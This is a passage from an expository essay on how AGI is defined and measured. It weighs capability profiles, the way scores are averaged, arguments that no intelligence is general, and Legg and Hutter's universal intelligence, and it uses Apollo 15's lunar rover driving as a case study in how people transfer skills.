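GPT-5's score seems to have been one point higher in an earlier version of the paper, since the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter reported 58%. A one-point difference hardly matters, because much of the scoring depends on judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of supplying a fixed, automatic test, and they expect different graders' totals to differ somewhat.

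Hendrycks and colleagues state an exact scoring rule for some tasks. Part of the reasoning score comes from puzzles that require finding the pattern in a set of shapes. A system below the human average gets 0% for these, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles gets 1%, and one at or above the 90th gets 2%, so nine in ten people would lose at least one percentage point. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient at everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree.

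*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the definition for stating precisely which humans the machine has to match, but finds an ambiguity in it, since Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it at every step. They deliberately omit physical skills because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its motors and sensors, so a system could reach 100% without ever having controlled a vehicle.

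### The missing memory

Neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage. The tests for it resemble ordinary life more than an exam. A tester might tell the system about several fictional people, teach it a cipher with a made-up name, or give it a 3,000-word story. The system then goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In a new session, with tools such as internet search switched off, the tester asks which of the people was the botanist, asks for a message in the cipher, or asks what the story's characters wanted.

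Hendrycks and colleagues describe the result as a form of amnesia, in which the AI has to relearn its context in every interaction. A human with this problem might manage the rover well on the first morning of practice but have to start over the next day.

Developers can work around the problem by putting everything that has happened so far into the text the model reads before each answer, or by letting it search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say that they create an illusion of generality. Their objection is partly about performance. Rereading everything is slow and expensive, and they argue that it fails on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context. This part of the objection is relevant even to someone who cares only about what a system can do, and who might otherwise reply that a person with a good notebook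 remembers appointments perfectly well.

The project website for *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it doesn't show whether any of the many models released since has filled the gap. The 57% figure is for GPT-5, which appeared in August 2025, and we shouldn't take it as an estimate for the AI of late 2026.

### Profiles without a total

Google DeepMind has moved from levels to a list of abilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their list also has ten entries, called faculties, but it differs from Hendrycks and colleagues' list in ways that matter for the rover. It treats learning as a separate faculty, which includes learning by practice, by watching others and from rewards and punishments. It also lists control of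 a body or a robot as one of the ways a system can produce output.

Evaluators would give a system many tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that nobody could have used in training. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a high school education. For each faculty, they would then report the percentage of people the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten numbers, which Burnell and colleagues do not add up. So far they have published profiles only for hypothetical systems.

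One of these hypothetical systems beats the median person on all ten faculties, which few people do. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would (1 in 2¹⁰). The true share must be higher, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, but it is presumably still well under half. Muehlhauser's worry about the vocational exams therefore applies here too, in a milder form, since a standard put together from the abilities of many people can exclude most of them.

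The other difficulty is deciding what to test. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including any built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from its harness (the software that controls what the model sees, what it can store and which tools it may use). They admit that this is a little like saying that a calculator makes someone more intelligent. A system with a built-in notebook might then pass a memory test that it would fail under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules, even with the same underlying model.

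### How an average can hide a gap

Adding up the abilities lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 90 for reading, 80 for arithmetic and 10 for memory. The *arithmetic mean*, the ordinary average, is

(90 + 80 + 10) / 3 = 60.

A system with 60 for everything has the same average, although it would probably make a much better assistant. The *geometric mean* multiplies the scores and, for three scores, takes the cube root:

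(90 × 80 × 10)^(1/3) ≈ 42.

The even system's geometric mean is still 60. The choice of mean also affects how much each improvement counts. Adding ten points to any of the uneven system's scores raises its arithmetic mean to about 63. Its geometric mean rises only to 43 if the points are added to reading, but to 52 if they are added to memory.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies this idea to the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both means belong to a family with an adjustable strictness *p*. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the mean is

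[(*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter than either (about 24 for the uneven system above). Fourati averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from the earlier total of 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

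The argument for a stricter mean is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and lasting knowledge needs long-term storage, so a very weak ability can limit what a system does with its strong ones. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage and still be severely impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. The choice of mean affects how far a system appears to be from AGI but not their definition of AGI, because a system reaches 100% only with full marks for every ability, and all the means are then equal.

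GPT-5's 24% also depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If we replaced the zero for memory storage with 1% instead, the combined figure would be about 36%. Fourati also tries raising only memory storage to 30%, which adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean but more than doubles the combined figure. So most of the gap between 58% and 24% comes from one failed ability, and we learn little from the combined figure that we couldn't learn from the profile.

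GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18%, depending on the settings, on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles. Fourati supports the 24% figure by arguing that it is closer to these scores than 58% is. But a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human abilities are different quantities, and there is no particular reason they should match.

A strict mean also gives odd results for people. A profoundly deaf mathematician would score close to zero for auditory processing, and a strict enough mean would bring her general intelligence score close to zero too. Burnell and colleagues remark that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, which seems right. Whether a gap is disabling depends on what the system has to do, and no formula for combining scores accounts for that.

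### Whether breadth predicts performance on the next task

People who define general intelligence by learning have a more basic objection. Developers can train a system on every domain that an evaluator might test. The system's broad success would then reflect the developers' thoroughness, which is Chollet's point about buying skill, and would not show how well it would do in a domain they had left out.

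A defender of breadth can reply that this is true of any one domain but not of a large sample. Suppose a system would fail one in ten of the tasks in a large collection, and an evaluator picks tasks from it at random. The chance of the system passing ten in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so ten passes prove little. But the chance of it passing 50 in a row is only about 0.5%. After 50 passes, the evaluator has good reason to expect the system to pass the next task, even without a theory of how it learned.

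This is a good reply, but it depends on two conditions. The developers must not have prepared the system for the particular tasks in the sample, and the next task must come from the same collection. Private test questions, which Burnell and colleagues recommend, help with the first condition. They don't fully solve the problem, because a question can be new while its domain is familiar, as with an unpublished calculus problem. To get evidence about new domains, the evaluator would have to keep entire domains secret, and the developers would have to leave them out of training. The second condition is harder to meet for the rover. Performance on fifty jobs drawn at random from those people do on Earth would be good evidence about a fifty-first, but someone would still have to argue that driving on the Moon is similar enough to those jobs.

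This kind of inference works well enough in people for a psychologist to estimate someone's ability from a dozen short tests, because the scores tend to correlate. Machines show signs of something similar. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computing used in pretraining. But Muehlhauser pointed out that the Kludge AI would probably show such correlations too. Faster hardware would improve many of its programs at once, even though none of them had learned anything from the others. GPT-5's profile, with full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, would also be extraordinary in a well-educated adult. High scores in some areas are evidently a poorer guide to the rest in a machine than in a person.

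By a rough count, only 15 of Hendrycks and colleagues' 100 points are for learning something new during the test. Ten of these are for memory storage, four for finding the rule behind a pattern, and one for a card-sorting game in which the sorting rule changes without warning. GPT-5 got 2 of the 15 points (13%) and 55 of the other 85 (65%). A system that could learn nothing after training could in principle still score 85%.

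Someone who defines AGI by breadth could answer much of the objection by giving learning more weight, or by requiring it, as Morris and colleagues do. An evaluator would then teach the system something unfamiliar and compare its progress with that of people given the same lessons. Burnell and colleagues' profile has a place for such results, but they report that learning is among the areas where good tests are most lacking.

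## The view that no intelligence is general

Most definitions of AGI, whether they stress learning or breadth, take people as the model of a general intelligence. Some researchers think this is a mistake. They think people are specialists too, and seem general only because we judge by tasks that people can do. Someone listing important mental abilities will probably mention planning, arithmetic and conversation, but not catching a moth in the dark by its echo, as a bat can. A test based on that list will make people look general and bats look narrow, but one based on what bats do would reverse the result.

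The same doubt applies to the lunar rover. Engineers designed it for people, with a seat and a control that fits a human hand, so a person who manages to drive it is using a new machine that was already adapted to human abilities. A human driver could not control a rover with forty legs that each needed a separate command ten times a second, but a fairly simple program might.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that no intelligence is general. Their co-authors include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent critic of the idea of AGI. They distinguish two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things. They reply that this adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that humanity can specialize in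 any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They reply that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, would lose to programs that are no longer hard to write, and that we call him good at chess because we compare him with other people.

They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for machines, while chess is the other way around. Our sense of which tasks are difficult seems to depend more on what our ancestors needed to survive than on the tasks themselves.

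The paradox is good evidence of human bias, but the chess example is weaker evidence against general intelligence than it seems, because it concerns how well people can do one task rather than the range of tasks they can learn. Carlsen became extremely good at a game that evolution had not prepared anyone for, although a machine can learn to play it better. Tasks that people could not learn with any amount of practice, such as holding a thousand random digits in mind after one glance, are better evidence of a limited range.

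### Three requirements for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to meet three conditions. It must describe something that can be built, at least in principle. It must be consistent, so if it claims generality, what it describes must really be general. And it must let researchers measure their progress toward AGI.

They find that every well-known definition fails at least one condition. Legg and Hutter's definition and the one from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind fail the first, because no finite system could perform strongly at so many tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult fails the second, because human cognition isn't general, and so does Chollet's definition, because he calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". OpenAI's charter fails the third, because an evaluator would have to keep testing against an ever-growing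 list of jobs. (The charter's wording also appears a second time in their table, credited by mistake to Morris and colleagues, and there it fails for inconsistency.)

According to the feasibility argument, a system has finite energy, so if it divides this among infinitely many tasks, each gets a share close to zero. This would be right if the tasks had nothing in common, but a child who has learned to read doesn't have to spend energy learning it again to study chemistry and then law. Morris and colleagues also require only a wide range of tasks, not an infinite one.

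The charge of inconsistency depends on taking "general" to mean "unlimited", which is not how people usually use the word. A general hospital is still general even though it doesn't treat animals. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the reply that this is only semantics, and answer that semantics matter when a field is naming its goal. They worry that researchers who believe people are general may try to imitate people and overlook valuable things that people can't do. That seems a fair worry about the direction of research, but researchers could address it by aiming beyond human abilities, without concluding that people have no generality.

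### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI), which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. The important measures are how long it takes to learn a new task and how many tasks it can learn. They expect progress to come from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabeled data, and from world models, which let it simulate the results of an action before acting. The definition does not require either method.

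This view is very close to defining general intelligence as the ability to learn new domains. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Chollet's definition is the most similar to theirs. Unlike him, they refuse to call a system with this ability general, and they reject human intelligence as the benchmark. The second difference is smaller than it seems, because testing whether a system exceeds humans at a task still requires measuring how well humans do it.

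The emphasis on specialization is also compatible with a very general learner. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. They point to the success of AlphaFold, which was built only for protein structures, and to negative transfer between tasks that a model learns together. These arguments concern the finished system. Steven Byrnes describes AGI as a single design whose copies each learn a different job, so one copy could learn to fold proteins and another to fold laundry. The two proposals would then differ mainly in what they call the design that both copies started from.

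SAI is a less exact measure than Chollet's formula. Its stated metric is speed alone, which can conflict with range. Suppose one system can learn ten tasks in an hour each, while another can learn a thousand tasks in two hours each. The first is faster, but most people would call the second more adaptable. The metric also leaves out priors and earlier experience, which Chollet's formula includes. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria for a useful task but deliberately leave the choice open, so two evaluators who agree on the definition could test for different things.

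LeCun has since expressed a stricter view. According to The Decoder, he says that people show intelligence when they solve a new problem without any prior training, and that current language models therefore aren't intelligent. The rover driver, who gets a little training first, would fit the SAI proposal better than this view.

### Why a single scale may not exist

The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that systems can be ranked from less to more general, because abilities trade off against each other. Young children's quick learning, for example, may be connected with their poor long-term planning. Someone who keeps trying new things will discover more than someone who sticks to a plan, but will finish fewer plans. A rover that explored this way might soon find out how its wheels behave on loose soil, but would also be more likely to tip over.

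In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel, two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, raise a broader objection. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. But they argue that there are a huge number of both, and no neutral way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. One researcher could choose weights and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, while another could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different number.

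People's strengths and weaknesses follow a pattern that is familiar to other people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with errors that hardly any human would make. An image classifier may label thousands of photographs correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one such mistake is weak evidence against a system's general intelligence, just as falling for an optical illusion is weak evidence against a person's. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test is weak evidence for a machine's general intelligence.

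Their list of human limits includes places as well as tasks. We fail at nearly all our goals in the deep sea, in the Earth's crust or in interstellar space. Some of these failures seem to have little to do with intelligence, since a person in the deep sea mainly lacks air. But the astronaut's success on the Moon also depends on more than intelligence, because other people had to supply a suit, a spacecraft and a vehicle. And if a language model failed because its server was in a desert with no electricity, that failure could be blamed on its surroundings too.

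Systems can sometimes be compared without a single scale. Suppose one system scores 70, 60 and 50 on three kinds of task and another scores 60, 40 and 50. The first has the higher weighted average as long as at least one of the first two tasks counts. The choice of weights can reverse the ranking only when each system is better at something. Even then, one system's range may be so much wider that hardly any reasonable weights would put the other ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this when they write that chess machines and autonomous vehicles are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric.

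### Adding up every computable environment

An obvious way to avoid favoring human tasks is to include every possible task. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure in *Universal Intelligence* does almost exactly this. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The reward measures how well the agent is doing, so it also defines the goal. For example, a chess environment could give a reward for winning.

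Legg and Hutter include every environment whose behavior a computer program could generate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all these environments μ. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

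Some such weighting is necessary because equal weights on infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favor simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. After 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, the next number expected on an intelligence test is 10. A more complicated rule, 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but we would consider a test that marked 58 as correct to be a poor one.

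A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. The complexities here are far smaller than real ones would be:

| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two buttons | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Finding the way through a maze | 4 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chess | 8 | 1/256 | 0 | 1 |

The simple learner scores 0.8/4 + 0.5/16, or about 0.231. The chess program scores 1/256, or about 0.004, although it plays perfectly. *Universal Intelligence* likewise argues that Deep Blue would score below a very basic agent that only keeps a table of which actions have brought reward. Legg and Hutter add that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people intervened.

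The measure corrects the bias toward human tasks, but it gives those tasks almost no weight. Driving a car on Earth, for example, is a single, very complex environment, so its weight is tiny. An agent could score high and still drive badly, at least at first. Even if someone could compute a machine's universal intelligence, the score would be little help in judging whether the machine could take over a rover.

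Legg and Hutter's measure gives every agent a score and doesn't require it to do well in every computable environment, so a system can have more or less universal intelligence without having the maximum. This also weakens one of the arguments for giving up on generality. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible because no finite system could do well in all of those environments.

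### No free lunch

Some critics argue that general intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem implies that no problem-solving method does better than any other on average across all possible problems, if each problem is weighted equally.

Suppose a driver has pressed the brake three times and the car has slowed down each time. For four presses there are 16 possible sequences of "slows" and "doesn't slow". Only two of them match the first three presses, one in which the car slows the fourth time and one in which it doesn't. If all 16 sequences are equally likely, a driver who expects the brake to work again is right exactly as often as one who expects it to fail. Under that assumption, experience doesn't help predict what happens next, so no method of learning from it does better than guessing.

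Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, infers from results of this kind that a learner can be general only relative to the problems it faces. A learner has to favor some patterns over others, and if it does well where those patterns occur, it must do badly where they don't. This is correct, but the problems in the world are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. Brakes that have worked usually go on working, and the laws of motion are the same on the Moon as on Earth, though gravity is weaker. *Universal Intelligence* gives essentially this reply to critics who cite the theorem, since its formula does not weight all environments equally.

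A learner that assumes only that simple regularities tend to continue might be able to learn driving, algebra and contract law. The same assumption would make it do badly in worlds where the past is no guide to the future, but nobody needs it to work there. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that makes no assumptions, but not one with a very wide range.

For the same reason, the theorem doesn't establish that specialists will outperform generalists. Goldfeder and colleagues cite it in arguing that a system that folds both proteins and laundry would probably fold proteins less well than a specialist. But a system could be excellent at both if it failed at problems with no pattern, because the theorem only constrains its average over all problems. Whether a specialist does better in practice depends on limited memory and computing power, and on how much the two tasks interfere with each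 other in training. The theorem doesn't help answer that question, though their example of AlphaFold is relevant to it.

### Who chooses the weights

Legg and Hutter's reply depends on having good weights, and the weights depend on the choice of *reference machine*, the idealized computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine, like changing the programming language, can change the length of the shortest program for an environment. *Universal Intelligence* treats this as a minor matter. A program written for one machine will run on another if we add a translator, so switching machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator.

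Changes within that limit can still reverse a ranking, because each bit changes a weight by a factor of two. Suppose we describe the three toy environments in a language that has chess built in. Chess now takes 1 bit, the buttons take 6 and the maze takes 8, so no complexity has changed by more than 7 bits. The chess program's score rises to 1/2 and the simple learner's falls to 0.8/64 + 0.5/256, or about 0.014, so the chess program now ranks higher, although neither agent has changed.

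In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. (Hutter co-invented the measure.) AIXI is a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under a given set of weights, so it gets the highest possible score under those weights. Under the weights from another reference machine, its score can be as close as we like to the minimum. With a suitable choice of machine, any computable policy, however stupid, can score as close as we like to the maximum. They conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

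One of their constructions shows how bad weights can also ruin an agent that learns. It uses a fixed policy, such as always turning left, and an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but never rewards it again once it deviates. If the weights make this environment likely enough, AIXI will keep turning left as long as it expects some reward from doing so. It never finds out that turning right is safe, because while it turns left, a normal world looks exactly the same as this environment.

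Nobody would choose such a machine except to prove a theorem, so one response is to allow only reasonable machines. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to pick the machine with the fewest internal states. Another idea is to require that the machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that we would then have to choose the standard machine. Having to choose is a serious problem for anyone who hoped for a measure without human judgment, but it matters less if we only want to know whether a learner is more general than a chess program, since that ranking reverses only if we practically write chess into the machine's language.

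### Generality relative to a list of tasks

Majumdar's preprint builds the same difficulty into its definition of AGI. A system is an AGI only relative to four things that the speaker has to specify: a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. The system must then meet nine conditions, including breadth, fast adaptation and reliable performance when tasks change slightly. Another condition is transfer, meaning that after practicing on some of the tasks, the system must do better on new ones than it would have without practice. This would exclude the Kludge AI, whose programs learn nothing from each other.

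The main theorem is that whether a system counts as an AGI can change with the mix of tasks. The proof considers a system that does well at one task and badly at another. The system passes when only the first task comes up and fails when only the second does. Majumdar infers that, unless the tasks are specified, calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning and predicting when AGI will arrive is a category error.

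A further theorem concerns small changes to the mix of tasks. Suppose the definition allows a system to fail on 5% of tasks, and the system succeeds at everything in the present mix, which consists of driving on roads. If tasks with rovers it can't operate replace 6% of the mix, it is no longer an AGI. Majumdar describes such changes as "arbitrarily small", which overstates the result, because the proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. Replacing 1% of the tasks would make no difference to this system. It would matter to one that already failed on 4.5%, but the same is true of any threshold when a system barely meets it.

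People should specify the tasks they mean, and many arguments about AGI would be shorter if they did. But needing to specify the tasks doesn't make the concept empty. A car's fuel consumption depends on the route, the load and the driver, so a figure alone is also incomplete. Regulators therefore fix a test cycle, and the result is still useful to drivers. However, manufacturers may design a car to do well on the test, and AI developers could do the same with a fixed set of tasks.

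### LeCun and Hassabis

These disagreements became public in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that the term is supposed to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves.

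Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any practical system must specialize to some degree because of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and the large models behind current AI come close to this. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess, because it is remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

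Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain could in principle compute anything, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

Hassabis's appeal to what a system could learn without limits seems to me a weak way to define general intelligence, because it would count too many systems as general.

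A program with unlimited time could also solve a great many problems by trying every possible solution in turn, but *Universal Intelligence* observes that this kind of success may not require much intelligence. People differ from such a program in how much they learn within a lifetime.

The argument from all possible functions has the opposite fault. A panel with 20 switches and a lamp has 2²⁰ switch settings, or about a million. If a rule determines whether the lamp is on for each setting, there are 2 to the power of about a million possible rules. Almost all of them have no pattern, so learning one would mean memorizing about a million unrelated facts. A person could learn only a negligible share of the rules, but this is weak evidence about how general human intelligence is, as is the no-free-lunch theorem.

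Hassabis's point about airplanes is better evidence than either. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt well within the range of tasks they evolved to do, but people did not evolve to design a 747. They could reply that designing one draws on abilities that did evolve, such as planning and spatial reasoning. If so, a small set of evolved abilities covers a very wide range of new tasks, which is roughly what people mean when they call humans general.

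The dispute was more about the concept of general intelligence than about the AI systems of the time. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that Hassabis considered those systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that LeCun did not think language models would lead to human-level intelligence either.

Both men could accept that generality comes in degrees. No finite learner can learn everything, but people can learn far more than chimpanzees, as Yudkowsky's comparison with other animals illustrates. A definition of AGI can refer to that difference without treating people's ability to learn as unlimited. It would still have to specify how wide the human range is, and experiments on transfer suggest that people carry less from one domain to another than the rover story implies.

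## How far people transfer what they know, on the Moon and in experiments

David Scott, the commander of Apollo 15, became the first person to drive on the Moon in July 1971, with James Irwin sitting beside him. NASA's *June 1971* describes their mission as the first to use the Lunar Roving Vehicle, so no earlier crew could tell them how it would handle. They are the closest real example we have of the driver in the analogy, and they reported how the rover behaved and roughly how long they took to get used to it.

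### One handle instead of a wheel and pedals

The driver controlled the rover with a single T-shaped handle between the two seats instead of a steering wheel and pedals, according to Boeing's *Lunar Roving Vehicle Operations Handbook* (1971). Tilting the handle forward made the rover go faster, and tilting it left or right steered. Sliding the whole handle backward applied the brakes, and sliding it back three inches set the parking brake. To reverse, the driver had to stop, flip a switch and tilt the handle backward.

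Some of this would surprise a car driver. The handle stayed where the driver left it, so the rover kept its speed setting when the driver let go, whereas a car slows down when the driver releases the pedal. Each wheel had its own electric motor, and there were no gears to change. The rear wheels steered as well as the front ones, so the rover could turn in a radius of about three meters, roughly its own length.

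Much of the driving was familiar too. The driver sat facing forward, steered around obstacles and slowed for bends. Someone who had never used the handle could probably have guessed what most of its movements did.

### Practice on Earth

The astronauts could not practice in the rover that flew, because its makers had built it to carry people only in the Moon's weak gravity. One of the two substitutes they used was the "1-g trainer", named for the Earth's gravity. It normally had car tires and had hydraulic disc brakes, while the rover had wire-mesh wheels and cable-operated drum brakes. The handle worked the brakes the same way in both vehicles. Boeing also gave the trainer dummy mechanisms for disconnecting a wheel or the steering, which didn't disconnect anything but let the crew rehearse the movements.

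The other was Grover, which three men at the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) built in four months. According to USGS's *Grover*, the vehicle's parts included Renault steering gear, Oldsmobile wheels and landing gear from a B-26 bomber. It weighed 800 pounds more than the rovers that went to the Moon. Astronauts drove it on a training ground near Flagstaff, Arizona, and beside the Rio Grande gorge in New Mexico, which resembles the valley that Apollo 15 was to visit. USGS says the crews needed driving practice because each wheel had its own motor.

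We know how much practice Scott and Irwin had by the middle of January 1971, six months before launch, from Brzezinski (2003), in *Apollo 15 Crew Training Log*, a transcript of handwritten notes. The entries that mention the rover or its substitutes add up as follows:

| Activity | Scott | Irwin |
|---|---|---|
| Grover, at Flagstaff | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 1-g trainer | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Rover mockup, mostly in spacesuits | 4 hours | 4 hours |
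| Stowing equipment on mockups of the rover and lander | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Briefings and meetings about the rover | 2 hours | 2 hours |

(The log calls the vehicle at Flagstaff "Groves", evidently a slip for Grover. It dates the sessions to November 1970, so USGS is probably a little late in dating its construction to 1971.)

Fewer than half of these hours involved driving, and the 8 hours on Grover probably overstate each man's time at the controls, because the two backup astronauts have the same hours on the same days and the four men presumably took turns. Scott and Irwin had more practice later. A photograph that NASA dates to March 1971 shows them on a geology field trip in New Mexico with Grover parked beside them, and NASA's *Apollo 15 35-Day Crew Schedule Distribution* lists rehearsals for unloading the rover on three consecutive days in June.

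Driving was still a small part of their preparation. The plan in the same NASA papers allowed 370 hours in the lunar module simulator, and Scott had already spent about 93 hours there a year before launch. This is weak evidence that the trainers expected the rover to be easy, because they may have given landing more time simply because a bad landing could kill the crew. Astronauts who had trouble driving could slow down or walk.

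### What changed on the Moon

Scott drove the rover a short distance to pick up equipment, then set off on the first long drive. He told Irwin to leave the geology until they had the rover under control. About four minutes later, according to the transcript in Working on the Moon's *LRV Performance* (2010), he told Houston that the rover handled quite well at an average of about 8 kilometers per hour. Within nine minutes he had found that the rear end swung out in turns at 10 to 12 kilometers per hour.

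He learned this while steering with only the rear wheels, because the front steering was not working that day. Joseph Allen in Houston compared it to steering a boat. The front steering worked again the next day after the crew switched it off and on. The designers had made the two steering systems independent in case one failed, but Scott still had to drive a vehicle that handled differently from the one he expected, in a place where nobody had driven before, and he managed within minutes.

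The crew's formal report gives a similar account. It describes the handling as "quite natural after several minutes of driving" and the 1-g trainer as adequate preparation, with two exceptions. From about 10 kilometers per hour, the rover needed roughly twice the trainer's distance to stop, and at 8 to 10 kilometers per hour, it responded poorly to sharp steering. The best way to avoid an obstacle was to slow to below 5 kilometers per hour, about walking pace, before turning.

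A simple model shows why a driver's sense of stopping distance might fail on the Moon. If the grip between wheels and ground is what limits braking, the stopping distance is

*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*),

where *v* is the speed, *μ* measures the grip and *g* is the strength of gravity. With the same speed and grip, dividing *g* by six makes the distance six times as long. The rover weighs less on the Moon, so its wheels press less firmly on the ground, but it has as much mass to stop as it had on Earth.

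The actual difference was smaller than this. Below 5 kilometers per hour, the rover stopped in about the same distance as the trainer. One likely reason is that gentle braking doesn't use all the available grip. The trainer also had different brakes, tires and weight. A driver who knew the physics could have predicted that stopping would take longer, but would have had to drive the rover to find out how much longer.

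Other cues were also unreliable. At one point all four wheels left the ground, and the driver could not feel it. When the rear wheels slid into a crater and bounced off its far wall, it looked to the crew as if the rover might roll over, but it stayed stable. Their stiff spacesuits passed the rover's jolts to the handle, so they learned to hold it lightly.

The biggest change from training was how closely the driver had to watch the ground. Craters a meter across were often invisible until the front wheels were 2 or 3 meters away, which gave Scott about a second to react at 10 kilometers per hour. When he drove directly away from the Sun, the shadows disappeared and the ground looked flat. Scott later recalled that he couldn't look down at the instruments even for a moment, so his success depended partly on Irwin, who read him the heading.

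### Which transfer the drive measured

The analogy is about what a driver carries over from a car, but Scott's few minutes of adjustment came after he had practiced on two vehicles that engineers built to resemble the rover. Those minutes measure transfer from the training vehicles to the rover. Transfer from cars would have shown up earlier, when he first used the handle on Earth. The training log records how long the practice sessions lasted but not how well anyone drove.

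To measure how much Scott and Irwin's experience with cars helped them, we would also need to know how long people who had never driven anything took to master the 1-g trainer, and NASA had no reason to find out. Their performance on the Moon would look the same whether driving a car had saved them a lot of practice or almost none.

They were also far from typical drivers. NASA's mission report says they had prepared for this flight for 20 months and had already completed a training cycle as part of the backup crew for Apollo 12. Both were pilots, and the handle was closer to an aircraft's control stick than to a steering wheel. Scott credited flying with teaching him to glance quickly between the view outside and the instruments. Some of the skill attributed to driving in the analogy may have come from flying.

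A careful commuter might still have managed the rover at walking pace with much less preparation than Scott, because below 5 kilometers per hour it steered responsively and braked much as the trainer did. Scott also adjusted to things that no trainer on Earth could fully reproduce. It is fair to say that people adapt quickly to driving on the Moon after purpose-built training, in a vehicle designed for them. But this is nearer transfer than the analogy suggests, because Scott's training already included so much of what he needed on the Moon.

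### Shared elements

Seventy years earlier, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had explained transfer in much the same way. Many teachers believed that difficult subjects such as Latin strengthened the mind in general. *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901) tested whether practice at one simple task improved performance at others.

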